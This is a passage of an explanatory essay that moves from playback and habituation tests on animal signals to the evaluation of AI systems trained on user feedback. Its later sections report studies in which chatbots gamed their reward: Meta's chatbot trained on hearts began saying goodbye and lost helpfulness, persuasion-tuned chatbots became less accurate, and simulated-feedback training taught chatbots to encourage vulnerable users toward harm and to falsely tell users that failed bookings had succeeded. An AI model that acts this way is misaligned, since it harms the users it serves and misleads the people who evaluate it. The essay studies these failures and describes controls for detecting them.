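ZF-AIM is a poor guide to what happens when a company trains a system on its audience's responses. James and colleagues describe it as a generative audio large language model, and such models normally learn to imitate recorded exchanges by predicting the next piece of a recording. The researchers also judged it by how natural its exchanges were rather than how many calls it could elicit from a bird. ABC News describes a similar arrangement in the same laboratory, where a computer answered finches in real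 time and the recordings were used to train the Earth Species Project's audio language model.

If ZF-AIM was trained in the usual way, its training did not reward it for alarming or interrupting birds to keep them calling. The experiment therefore shows how to validate a signal that nobody can interpret, but not how a model rewarded for getting replies would affect the same birds.

Natural-looking replies also don't reveal what either party said. James doesn't expect ever to translate a finch's call into a human word. He hopes to find a link between form and function, and told ABC News that he wonders, for example, whether a female that lengthens her call is trying harder to get a reply. An ablation could partly answer this. If a female lengthened her calls whenever the model stopped replying and shortened them when it resumed, that would fit James's suggestion, but it would also fit the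 idea that silence agitates her and agitated birds make longer calls. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could check whether longer calls get more replies from other finches, and whether she also lengthens her calls when something unrelated disturbs her.

James now hopes to extend the approach to other species. In Earth Species Project's *Meet the Researchers Unlocking the Future of Animal Communication Research*, he describes a framework for comparing how animals interact with playbacks of increasing complexity, from very simple to sophisticated and interactive. This kind of comparison would be useful to any operator. If a simple system that answers every call after half a second had the same effect as a large model, the effect could not depend on anything that only the large model does.

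### Testing which signals receivers treat as the same

Receivers usually stop reacting to a signal that repeats without consequence. Researchers can use this habituation, a decline that is not due to sensory or muscular fatigue, to ask whether an animal distinguishes one signal from another. The test has four steps:

1. Play signal A repeatedly until the response has clearly fallen.
2. Play signal B and measure the response.
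3. Compare it with the response to B from receivers that have not just heard A.
4. Play a signal known to provoke a strong response.

If the response recovers at step 2, the receivers can tell A from B. If it stays low for B and recovers at step 4, they probably treat A and B as alike in whatever matters to that response. If it stays low even at step 4, the test is uninformative, because the receivers may be tired or may have stopped attending to the loudspeaker.

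A simple measure of recovery is

recovery = (response to B after A − last response to A) / (response to B when fresh − last response to A)

Suppose a monkey looks towards the loudspeaker for 8 seconds when it hears B fresh, and for 1 second at the last repetition of A. If it then looks for 2 seconds when it hears B, recovery is 1/7, or about 14%, and most of the habituation to A has carried over. If it looks for 7 seconds, recovery is 86% and little of the habituation has carried over. The measure is unreliable when the fresh response to B is weak, because the divisor is close to zero.

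In *Assessment of meaning and the detection of unreliable signals by vervet monkeys* (1988), Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth used this method on wild monkeys in Kenya. Vervets have different alarm calls for different predators. According to DLD News, a monkey that hears the leopard call should climb a tree, while one that hears the eagle call should hide under something. Vervets also have two calls for meeting another group, the "wrr" and the "chutter", which sound different but concern much the same event.

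Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's wrr to members of its own group when no other group was around. The listeners gradually stopped looking towards the loudspeaker. The researchers then played a chutter from either the same monkey or a different one. In other trials, they repeated a monkey's leopard alarm and followed it with an eagle alarm.

| Repeated call | New call | Response to the new call |
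|---|---|---|
| One monkey's wrr | The same monkey's chutter | Stayed low |
| One monkey's wrr | Another monkey's chutter | Recovered |
| One monkey's leopard alarm | The same monkey's eagle alarm | Recovered |

The first row is the most informative, because the monkeys acted as though a caller that was wrong about another group in one call would be wrong about it in another. If they had compared the calls only by sound, the chutter should have revived their interest. The second row shows that the listeners had not just tired of the experiment, and that they kept track of who was calling.

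The third row is harder to interpret. The listeners may have responded to the eagle alarm because it concerned a different predator. However, ignoring a real eagle can be fatal, while ignoring a rival group usually isn't, so a monkey might respond to any new alarm, even from a caller it had come to distrust. The experiment also taught monkeys to disregard a group member's calls, which could have endangered them if a predator had arrived soon afterwards. Operators should therefore avoid habituating animals to alarm calls when they could test the same thing with a harmless call.

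Klaus Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth found a way to test alarm calls without many repetitions. In *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate* (1999), they studied wild Diana monkeys in Ivory Coast, whose males give different alarm calls for leopards and crowned eagles. Females give their own alarm calls in response to both the predators and the males' alarms. The researchers played a group one sound, waited about five minutes, and then played the sound of a predator. The table shows the design for eagle shrieks. They used the same design for leopard growls.

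| First sound | Second sound | Do the two sound alike? | Same predator? | Females' alarm calls to the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle shrieks | Eagle shrieks | Yes | Yes | Few |
| A male's eagle alarm | Eagle shrieks | No | Yes | Few |
| A male's leopard alarm | Eagle shrieks | No | No | Many |

Females reacted less to an eagle's shrieks after hearing a male's eagle alarm, much as they did after hearing the eagle itself, even though the alarm sounds nothing like an eagle. The leopard alarm did not reduce their reaction, so they had not merely tired of calling or got used to the loudspeaker. Evidently they had already learned from the eagle alarm that an eagle was nearby.

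Some philosophers would want more evidence before crediting the monkeys with a concept of an eagle. The females may have learned only that the alarm and the shrieks tend to occur together, so that either sound puts them in the same state of readiness. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. An operator who only needs to predict how monkeys will behave can often leave the question open, because the monkeys would react the same way to the next shriek under either one.

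### Placing a generated call among natural ones

These experiments show which signals receivers treat as similar, but not what the signals are about. If Cheney and Seyfarth had known nothing about vervets, they would have learned only that a wrr and a chutter from the same monkey are largely interchangeable. They could relate the calls to encounters with other groups only because researchers had watched the monkeys give them.

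An operator can test a generated call this way by using a natural call of known function as A and the generated call as B. If animals that have stopped reacting to a natural contact call also ignore the generated one, they probably hear it as a contact call. If they start reacting again, the operator should find out why before playing the generated call more widely. A generated call could also be the first sound in the Diana monkey design. If it reduced the females' reaction to eagle shrieks but not to leopard growls, it would probably be working as an eagle alarm. Like any playback experiment, either test needs several generated and several natural recordings.

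Such a test would miss some features that receivers respond to. A call might count as a contact call and also sound like a dead relative, but a listener that has lost interest in contact calls may no longer show whether it noticed the resemblance. The vervets paid attention to which individual was calling, and a label such as "contact call" can leave that out.

Habituation tests work with people too. Suppose a shop has sent so many "last chance" emails that customers have stopped opening them, and its model now proposes the subject line "Your basket is about to expire". If customers who ignored the old emails also ignore the new one, while customers who never received the old ones open it, then customers probably see both lines as the same appeal. The shop should also check that the first group still opens other emails from it, such as delivery notices, because they may have filtered out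 everything it sends.

### Asking zebra finches to sort their own calls

Julie Elie and her colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that zebra finches mix up calls with similar meanings more than calls that sound alike. They found this by training the birds instead of using habituation. In tests of this kind, a bird pecks a key to hear a call. Calls of one type bring food if the bird waits, and the bird learns to skip the others by pecking again. Its mistakes show which calls it finds hard to tell apart.

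Greenwood reports that Elie told UC Berkeley News the birds distinguish calls very well when their meanings clearly differ, even if they sound similar. Elie also said the birds' mistakes are evidence of a "mental representation of the meaning".

The philosopher Jonathan Birch praised Elie in Geographical for asking the finches "whether she's got the meanings right". The experiment does test the researchers' categories on the birds, which is much better than leaving them untested. But the researchers first decided which calls had similar meanings by watching when birds gave them, so the result confirms that situations people consider similar are also similar to finches in some way. It doesn't show whether a finch hears "danger", "fly" or something for which people have no word.

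Training has advantages over habituation because one bird can complete thousands of trials, and its motivation comes from food rather than the call. But the training itself may teach the bird a distinction that it ignores in normal life. Researchers testing generated calls should therefore train birds on natural calls only, then introduce generated ones without rewarding responses to them. If birds trained to wait after distress calls also waited after the generated calls, that would be good evidence that the generated calls belong with distress calls.

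Mo reports that a team led by Michael Pardo found signs that African elephants address calls to particular individuals. Elephants reacted more strongly to recordings of calls originally addressed to them than to other calls, so they probably weren't responding to the caller's voice or mood alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the part of the call that works like a name, and finding that part would require editing the recordings.

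### Looking for features inside the generator

All the tests so far require the researcher to choose which feature to change, and with an unfamiliar communication system it may not be obvious which one to try first. A generator trained on recordings may help, because it has to learn regularities in them to produce realistic sounds, and researchers can examine it without disturbing an animal.

Gašper Beguš, Andrej Leban and Shane Gero (2026) took this approach to sperm whale codas, the short sequences of clicks that the whales exchange. They trained a generator to turn a list of numbers into sound, and a second network to distinguish that sound from real codas. The generator never received a recording, so it could produce sounds that passed as real only by learning what real codas have in common. They also trained a third network to recover some of the numbers from the sound, which encouraged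 the generator to use each of those numbers consistently.

The researchers then set one number at a time to extreme values, well beyond those used in training, and measured how the output changed. Let *G* be the generator, *z* the list of numbers, and *f* some property of the sound, such as how many clicks it contains. The effect of setting the number *z*ⱼ to the value *v* is

effect = average of *f*(*G*(*z*)) with *z*ⱼ = *v*, minus average of *f*(*G*(*z*)) with *z*ⱼ = 0

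The researchers set *z*ⱼ themselves and let the other numbers vary at random, so a difference shows what *z*ⱼ causes in the generator. Extreme values make the property that *z*ⱼ controls stand out from the rest.

The method picked out the number of clicks and the regularity of their timing, which biologists already thought were important. It also picked out the average frequency of the sound and the acoustic regularity of the coda, which they had paid less attention to. It is encouraging that the method found the familiar properties without having them specified in advance, and this makes the newer ones worth testing. Mo describes related work by Project CETI, which found that the whales combine different rhythms and tempos, and sometimes lengthen a sequence or add a click. Nobody yet knows what many of these combinations convey.

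The causal claim is only about the generator. A property could be useful for imitating codas and mean nothing to whales. Average frequency, for example, might differ between recordings because of the whale's distance or direction, or the microphone. The generator would have to reproduce such differences for its output to pass as real recordings. Extreme settings may also produce sounds that no whale would make. Researchers could first check whether the pattern holds when the same whale is recorded by different equipment. They would then have to play codas that differ only in average frequency to whales and see whether the whales behave differently.

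*FinchGPT* (2025) illustrates the same gap with birdsong. The researchers wrote the songs of Bengalese finches as text, with symbols for syllables, and trained a language model to predict them. The model's performance changed markedly when they restricted how much of the earlier song it could use. This is good evidence that syllables depend on others much earlier in the song, but not that listening finches notice, since a song can contain patterns that listeners ignore. A habituation test could settle this fairly directly. Researchers would repeat a normal song until a bird lost interest, then play a version that kept every short sequence intact but broke the long-range pattern.

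Some generators are easier to probe because people designed their controls. Physics World's *Wild songbirds respond to mathematically synthesized song* describes a mathematical model whose synthetic songs wild birds respond to. One of the researchers, Gabriel Mindlin, plans to change its parameters to find out what makes a song more intimidating to males and more attractive to females. He hopes the model will also connect these features to the bird's anatomy or physiology. A neural network's songs may sound more realistic, but nobody knows beforehand what any of its internal parameters control. A team that cares more about explanation than realism might reasonably prefer the simpler model.

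Companies can probe their own systems too. They train many chatbots using a model that predicts which replies users will approve of. An operator can add a compliment to each of a thousand replies and measure how much the predicted approval rises. If it rises substantially, the chatbot has probably learned to give compliments. Users may react differently, because the predictor may have picked up quirks of the people whose ratings trained it. Probing is still worth doing first, since it costs almost nothing and can narrow a long list of features to the few worth testing in a trial.

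### Varying one property of a message at random

Suspected features are easier to test on people than on whales, because operators can edit a message written for people and know roughly what they have changed. For example, the operator of a chatbot that encourages people to book an overdue dental check-up might suspect that bookings depend on whether the message flatters the reader, whether it sounds certain or hedged, and whether it gives one fact or four.

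The operator writes each message in versions that differ in one property, and assigns them to people at random. Everything else should stay fixed, including the sender, the time and the booking link. This is difficult because changing one property can change another. A message with three facts is longer than a message with one, so the shorter version needs neutral text to match its length. A more certain version may leave out a caveat that readers needed, in which case the operator is partly testing the effect of omitting it. Raters who don't know the purpose of the trial can score the versions for flattery, certainty and warmth. If the flattering version also scores much higher for warmth, the operator has changed two properties. The trial should include many different messages, each written in every version, so that the result does not depend on the wording of one message.

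Effects are also harder to isolate in conversations, as in interactive playback, because a flattering reply may change the user's next message and every reply after it. If the operator assigns each person a flattering or a plain chatbot for the whole conversation, the comparison measures the effect of consistent flattery. To measure the effect of a single flattering reply, the operator can randomise whether each reply flatters and look at what the user does immediately afterwards. The two results can differ because a user may like the first compliment but be annoyed by the tenth.

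### Features that work only in combination

Testing properties one at a time assumes that each has the same effect whatever the others are. Suppose that the true booking rates for the dental messages are these:

| | Hedged | Certain |
|---|---|---|
| No flattery | 10% | 14% |
| Flattery | 14% | 6% |

An operator who starts with the plain, hedged message and changes one property at a time will find that flattery and certainty each raise the rate from 10% to 14%. A message that is both flattering and certain has a rate of only 6%, perhaps because it sounds like a sales pitch, whereas adding the separate effects would lead the operator to expect 18%. The interaction, which is the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects, is 6 − 14 − 14 + 10 = −12 percentage points.

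Flattery helps a hedged message and badly weakens one that sounds certain, but averages would not reveal this either. Across both levels of certainty, messages with flattery get 10% and messages without it get 12%, so flattery seems only slightly harmful.

Ablation can fail in the opposite way when features are redundant. Suppose a bird approaches a call if either its pitch or its rhythm is right. Researchers who remove each cue separately see no change and conclude that neither matters, even though the bird would ignore a call that lacked both. When removing single features from a working signal has no effect, it is worth removing them in pairs.

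Real receivers combine features in unexpected ways. A male túngara frog courts with a call, an inflating vocal sac and ripples in the water. James, who studies these frogs, describes how a robotic frog with an inflatable sac lets researchers control parts of this display. Ryan Taylor and Michael Ryan reported in *Interactions of Multisensory Components Perceptually Rescue Túngara Frog Mating Signals* (2013) that two relatively unattractive signals, one heard and one seen, became attractive to females when arranged in the right pattern, so an experimenter who had tested each signal alone would have discarded both.

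The remedy is a factorial experiment, in which the operator tests the properties in combination. With two properties there are four kinds of message, and each person gets one. Let *N* be the total number of people, divided equally among the four, and let σ be the standard deviation of the response. The standard errors are then

- average effect of one property: 2σ/√*N*
- interaction between two properties: 4σ/√*N*

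The average effect compares one half of the sample with the other, but the interaction is the difference between two differences, each estimated from half the people. Its standard error is therefore twice as large, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. With booking rates near 10%, σ is about 0.3. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect, the operator would need about 7,000 people if it is an average effect and about 28,000 if it is an interaction. A 12-point interaction, as in the example, would require fewer than 1,000.

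A company with a million users can do this, but a team with 22 sparrows cannot. Researchers with few animals usually have to choose one or two combinations in advance, based on what they know about the species or have learned from probing a generator.

Ten properties with two versions each give 1,024 kinds of message and 45 pairs of properties. The operator doesn't have to test every kind, because if a computer sets each property at random for each message, every message contributes to the estimates for all ten. But testing all 45 pairs for interactions at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives even if no two properties interacted. The operator should therefore test any surprising combination again in a second trial with new people and new messages. There are too many combinations of three or more properties for any trial to check them all.

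Random variation also tests only the properties that someone thought to vary. The operator can estimate how much the trials missed by trying to reproduce the effect. Suppose the AI's dental messages raise bookings by 10 points over a plain reminder. The operator asks a competent writer for new messages with only the features that the trials identified, and compares them with the AI's messages and the plain reminder. If the new messages raise bookings by 9 points, the operator has identified most of what works. If they raise bookings by 3, most of the effect comes from something unidentified, which the operator is still sending to everyone who gets the AI's messages.

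## Testing whether training on the response has lost the intended effect

Training a system on receivers' responses strengthens whatever raises those responses, including features that no trial has identified. This usually helps at first, because chatbot users, for example, give more thumbs-up to answers that solve their problems. But they also give thumbs-up to flattery, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot too flattering. Thumbs-up are a proxy, a measure used in place of the intended effect because it is easier to observe. Over-optimisation is training on a proxy past the point where the intended effect stops improving. The proxy keeps rising after that point, so the operator can detect the problem only with a held-out measure, an outcome never used to train or select the system.

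### Exaggerated signals that animals prefer to real ones

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Around 1950 the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. He also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. In the 1980s, biologists in Western Australia saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a female but far larger.

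Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. In a gull colony, the reddest moving thing near a chick's face is almost always a bill bringing food, so pecking at red works well. There were no red rods in the colonies where gulls evolved, so chicks faced no selection to avoid them.

Suppose an operator who knew nothing about gulls trained an image generator to get more pecks from chicks. Records from the colony would show a strong correlation between pecking and being fed, and early versions of the image might well look more and more like a parent. With further training, the generator would probably produce something like the rod, which gets more pecks than a parent but provides no food. The correlation is real, but it comes from pecks at natural bills, so it doesn't predict whether a chick that pecks at a rod will be fed.

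An exaggerated signal can still serve the operator's purpose. If an unnaturally attractive call brings terns to a safe island and they breed there, the exaggeration has done no obvious harm.

### How far selection can go before it backfires

Part of the gap between a proxy and the intended effect is simply noise. Suppose that a proxy score equals the true value of a reply plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. If an operator picks replies whose proxy score is *s* above average, their true value is on average only

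*s* × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

above average. If the two variances are equal, the operator gets half the improvement that the proxy promises. The true value never falls, however, so noise of this kind can make training disappointing but cannot make it harmful. For the true value to fall, the proxy must go wrong in a particular way at high scores, as pecking does with red rods.

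Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how selecting replies with a reward model affects their "true" score. Asking people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large model to supply the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements to predict which replies it would score higher. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model then wrote *n* replies and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. As *n* grew, the true score of the selected replies first rose and then fell.

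To describe this, they needed a measure of how far selection had moved the system. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new system's replies, of the logarithm of how much likelier each reply is than it was under the starting model. For best-of-*n* it is approximately log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Let *d* be its square root. The curve they fitted is

true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

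where the true reward is zero for the starting model, *a* is the initial benefit of selection, and *b* measures how quickly the benefit wears off. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, it looks like this:

| *d* | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 (the peak) |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At *d* = 10 the receivers are no better off than before training, although the proxy may be at its highest yet. These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative. Even with *n* = 60,000, the researchers reached only about *d* = 3.2, and reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion replies to each prompt. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model over many steps, can move it much further. The fitted curve for that method is *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with different values of *a* and *b*. Reinforcement learning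 also needs a larger *d* for the same benefit, so an operator shouldn't use *d* to compare systems trained by different methods.

A curve fitted to early results can help an operator decide where to take measurements, but it can't replace them, because a small measurement error can greatly change the calculated stopping point. In the example, measurements of 0.9 at *d* = 1 and 1.6 at *d* = 2 correctly put the peak at 5. If a small error turned the second measurement into 1.7, the same calculation would put the peak at 9.5, where the true reward has almost vanished.

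*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a reward model. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not eliminate the problem.

More feedback increases the possible gain from training, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on what any system can gain from *M* comparisons between replies. Roughly, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log *M* or with *d*, the distance from the starting model, whichever is smaller. An operator should therefore let *d*² grow only about as fast as log *M*, because the data cannot support moving the model further. In the paper's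 experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model judged the replies, and the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. If the rule held exactly, this 500-fold increase would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

The rule fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to *M* or its square root, although growth in proportion to log *M* fitted nearly as well. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao's team has tested the rule on human preferences. If it holds for people, collecting more clicks is an expensive way to postpone over-optimisation, and the money may be better spent on measuring the intended effect.

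### Digital moths hunted by live blue jays

When a system changes during training, the responses may not be the cause, and an experiment on evolution shows how to find out. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) bred digital moths whose survival depended on four captive blue jays. Each moth was a small grey triangle with wing markings specified by a string of virtual genes. A computer displayed the moths one at a time on a speckled background, and a jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet. Moths that the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to breed as the average moth they found. The researchers ran three separate lineages from the same parents for 100 generations, with 200 moths in each generation.

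An index of how well the moths matched the background rose from 0.47 to about 0.60. The researchers had also bred 200 control lineages from the same parents with the same mutation rate, but these moths reproduced at random, without exposure to jays. They became harder to see too, because the original parents happened to be a little more conspicuous than randomly bred moths usually are. All three jay lineages still ended up significantly better hidden than the controls, so the jays made a difference, but comparing the moths only with the original parents would have exaggerated the jays' effect.

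In a second set of 200 control lineages, a computer selected moths using a formula based on how often the jays found moths hidden to a given degree. These moths became even better hidden than those hunted by jays, but less varied. Real jays tended to miss a well-hidden moth if it looked unlike the last one they had found, which gave unusual moths an advantage that the formula left out. The jays' effect on variety was less consistent than their effect on camouflage, since only two of the three jay lineages became more varied than the randomly bred moths.

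In the jay experiment, the response selected for (being overlooked) was itself the effect of interest, so there was no over-optimisation. The experiment is useful here because an operator can copy its controls.

### A control trained on shuffled responses

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up from 100,000 conversations. It should also train a second copy of the starting model with the same conversations, settings and number of updates, after randomly reassigning the thumbs-up among the replies. The second copy gets as many thumbs-up, but they carry no information about what users liked.

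The company then tests all three models on new users. Let *E* be the intended effect, such as the share of users whose problem is still solved a week later. The total change splits into two parts:

*E*(real) − *E*(start) = [*E*(real) − *E*(shuffled)] + [*E*(shuffled) − *E*(start)]

The first bracket is what the users' responses contributed, and the second is what the extra training would have done anyway. If the starting model solves 60% of problems, the model trained on shuffled responses solves 63% and the model trained on the real ones solves 64%, then the users' approval added only 1 percentage point. The other 3 came from something else, perhaps practice on the kinds of question that users ask.

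The operator has to decide which responses to shuffle together. Users may give more thumbs-up for recipes than for tax advice, and some users approve of nearly everything, so shuffling across all conversations destroys information about topics and users as well as about replies. Shuffling only among replies on the same topic, or to the same user, preserves the topic or user information and isolates the effect of the information about replies, which is probably what the operator wants to test. If the system keeps learning from live users, the shuffled version needs its own group of users, whose responses the computer shuffles before each update.

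One training run of each kind is not enough, since two runs on identical data can differ by chance. Bond and Kamil could run hundreds of control lineages because those needed no birds. A company may have to settle for several runs of a smaller model. It could also copy Bond and Kamil's second control by training a model on a simple formula, such as one that rewards compliments. If that model had the same effect on users as the one trained on real thumbs-up, the chatbot would have learned little from the thumbs-up beyond giving compliments.

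### Advertisements trained on clicks

Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the tool's model on clicks. Many advertisers had already run ads that differed only in their wording, so the researchers knew which wording had won more clicks. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and then trained the text generator to score highly on it.

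For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly given either the new model or an older one that imitated well-written ads. The new model raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (P = 0.03). Advertisers given the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked what it wrote.

This is strong evidence that training on past clicks can increase clicks from real people, but weaker evidence that it increases sales. The trial measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and versions that advertisers created. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that clicks usually stand in for purchases, the true goal, which they found too rare and noisy to train on. Yet they call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which depends on what people buy after they click. A headline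 that makes an offer look better than it is could raise clicks and leave sales unchanged.

A measure can be too noisy for training but good enough for testing. Training requires a score for each piece of text, and most ads lead to few purchases. A test requires only the total for each group. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, the test needs roughly fifty times as many views to detect the same proportional change in purchases as in clicks. That is a lot of views for a small shop, but it may be feasible for a company that can pool the results of tens of thousands of advertisers.

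The trial also had no shuffled control. The older model had learned to write ads only by imitation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the information in the clicks from the effects of other parts of the new training, such as a penalty the researchers added because the model tended to write overlong ads. An advertiser can still use the comparison to choose between the two models, but it doesn't show how much of any difference between them is due to the clicks.

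### A chatbot trained on hearts

In an experiment with its chatbot, Meta measured more than the trained response and found problems. Users of Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, which the company calls a "Love" reaction, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose to train on hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

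The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, and it seemed to do so very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. But they had not optimised any of those versions for hearts.

They then trained three otherwise identical chatbots with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

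| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and in one example the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Farewells were a sign that an ordinary conversation had gone well, but producing more of them did not make more conversations go well.

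Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells from the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts and considered it a healthy balance. But it used "bye" almost three times as often as the version with no weight on hearts, so the problem had probably begun before it was obvious from reading the replies.

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The researchers assigned users to the versions but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, which is pseudoreplication. Even on that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase in hearts runs from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score came from another reward model that all three chatbots had been trained on, so it was not a held-out measure. Part of its decline may only mean that hearts took up a larger share of the training. Measuring whether users came back would have been a better test, since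 that was a large part of the reason for choosing hearts.

### Persuasion that costs some accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did measure an outcome that the training did not target. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the chatbots made. An AI model with web search did most of the checking, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

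The second experiment compared two ways of training open models to persuade. In one, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest prediction. In the other, the chatbot learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

| Training | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
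|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Choosing the best of 12 replies is mild selection, with a *d* of only about 1.25 for each reply, but it made the chatbots both more persuasive and less accurate. That is not a problem for someone who only wants to win votes, but for a health service that wants people to hold well-founded opinions, persuasion has become a less reliable sign of the intended effect.

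The most persuasive chatbots made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. But the errors probably didn't make them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points but it did not become more persuasive. An operator might therefore be able to remove the errors and keep most of the persuasion, for instance by checking claims before sending them.

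Response training by imitation did no measured harm, but it did not achieve its purpose either. The gain in accuracy may have come from the conversations themselves, many of which were with a stronger model, GPT-4o. A shuffled control, trained on randomly chosen conversations instead of the most persuasive ones, would have tested this.

### Harm to a small minority of users

All these results are averages, and a system can learn to treat a few people very differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded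 encouragement to act on the urge.

Even when only 2% of users were of this second kind, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions. It encouraged them while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

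Suppose the chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of these vulnerable users and to nobody else. Only 1.8% of all users would be affected, so average satisfaction would barely reflect the harm. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user.

Average divergence from the starting model can be just as misleading. If training changes the replies to 2% of users by a divergence of 25 (*d* = 5) and leaves the rest unchanged, the average divergence is only 0.5 (*d* = 0.7). A better check is to give the old and new models the same real conversations and read the ones where their replies differ most.

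Obvious remedies worked only in part. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, a travel-booking chatbot stopped falsely telling users that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk them out of booking instead. Adding standard safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting.

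Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and the vulnerable ones may have rewarded harm more reliably than real people would. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can learn in training to identify such a minority if it exists. It doesn't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, or how often commercial systems have learned to encourage it.

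### Why simulated receivers cannot replace real ones

Simulated users cost little, and a chatbot that encourages one of them to take drugs harms no one. They can also predict some human responses surprisingly well. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for 20 simulated people, each based on a short biography. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred.

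They then showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before this training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated customers' rate of about 55.9%. But this result covers only one model and one task, and people said which description made them likelier to buy, which may not match what they would actually buy.

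Training also increased harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that the researchers highlight. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing false information rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training on an audience's approval doesn't always make a model less truthful.

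The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, instead of by biography. The models again became better at winning approval. Populist election messages and misleading sales pitches again became more common, but on average false election claims did not increase and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harms an operator finds can therefore depend on how the audience is described.

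A simulated receiver is a proxy. Its makers can check it against signals people have already responded to, but training produces new signals and may push them towards whatever the simulation gets wrong. Meta's reward model predicted hearts very well until the company trained a chatbot on it, and the chatbot began producing farewells. The formula that replaced the blue jays matched how well they found hidden moths on average, but it produced different moths than live jays did.

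Simulations may also reward the wrong things. El and Zou note that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style, while real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. One trained model falsely claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which a simulated customer could not check because it would never receive the case. Similarly, a simulated user may report feeling less lonely, but the simulation would not show whether a real user had begun to neglect their friends.

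Simulated receivers are best for rejecting bad systems early and looking for harms that would be unethical to provoke in people. An operator that also wants to predict benefits with them should compare them with real receivers again after each substantial round of training, using signals from the newly trained system.

### Finding the point where the curves part

To find out when training stops helping, the operator saves copies of the system, called checkpoints, during training. The operator then tests them on receivers who had no part in the training, because the people who supplied the feedback may have grown used to the system, and the system may have adapted to their quirks. The prompts or situations should also be new.

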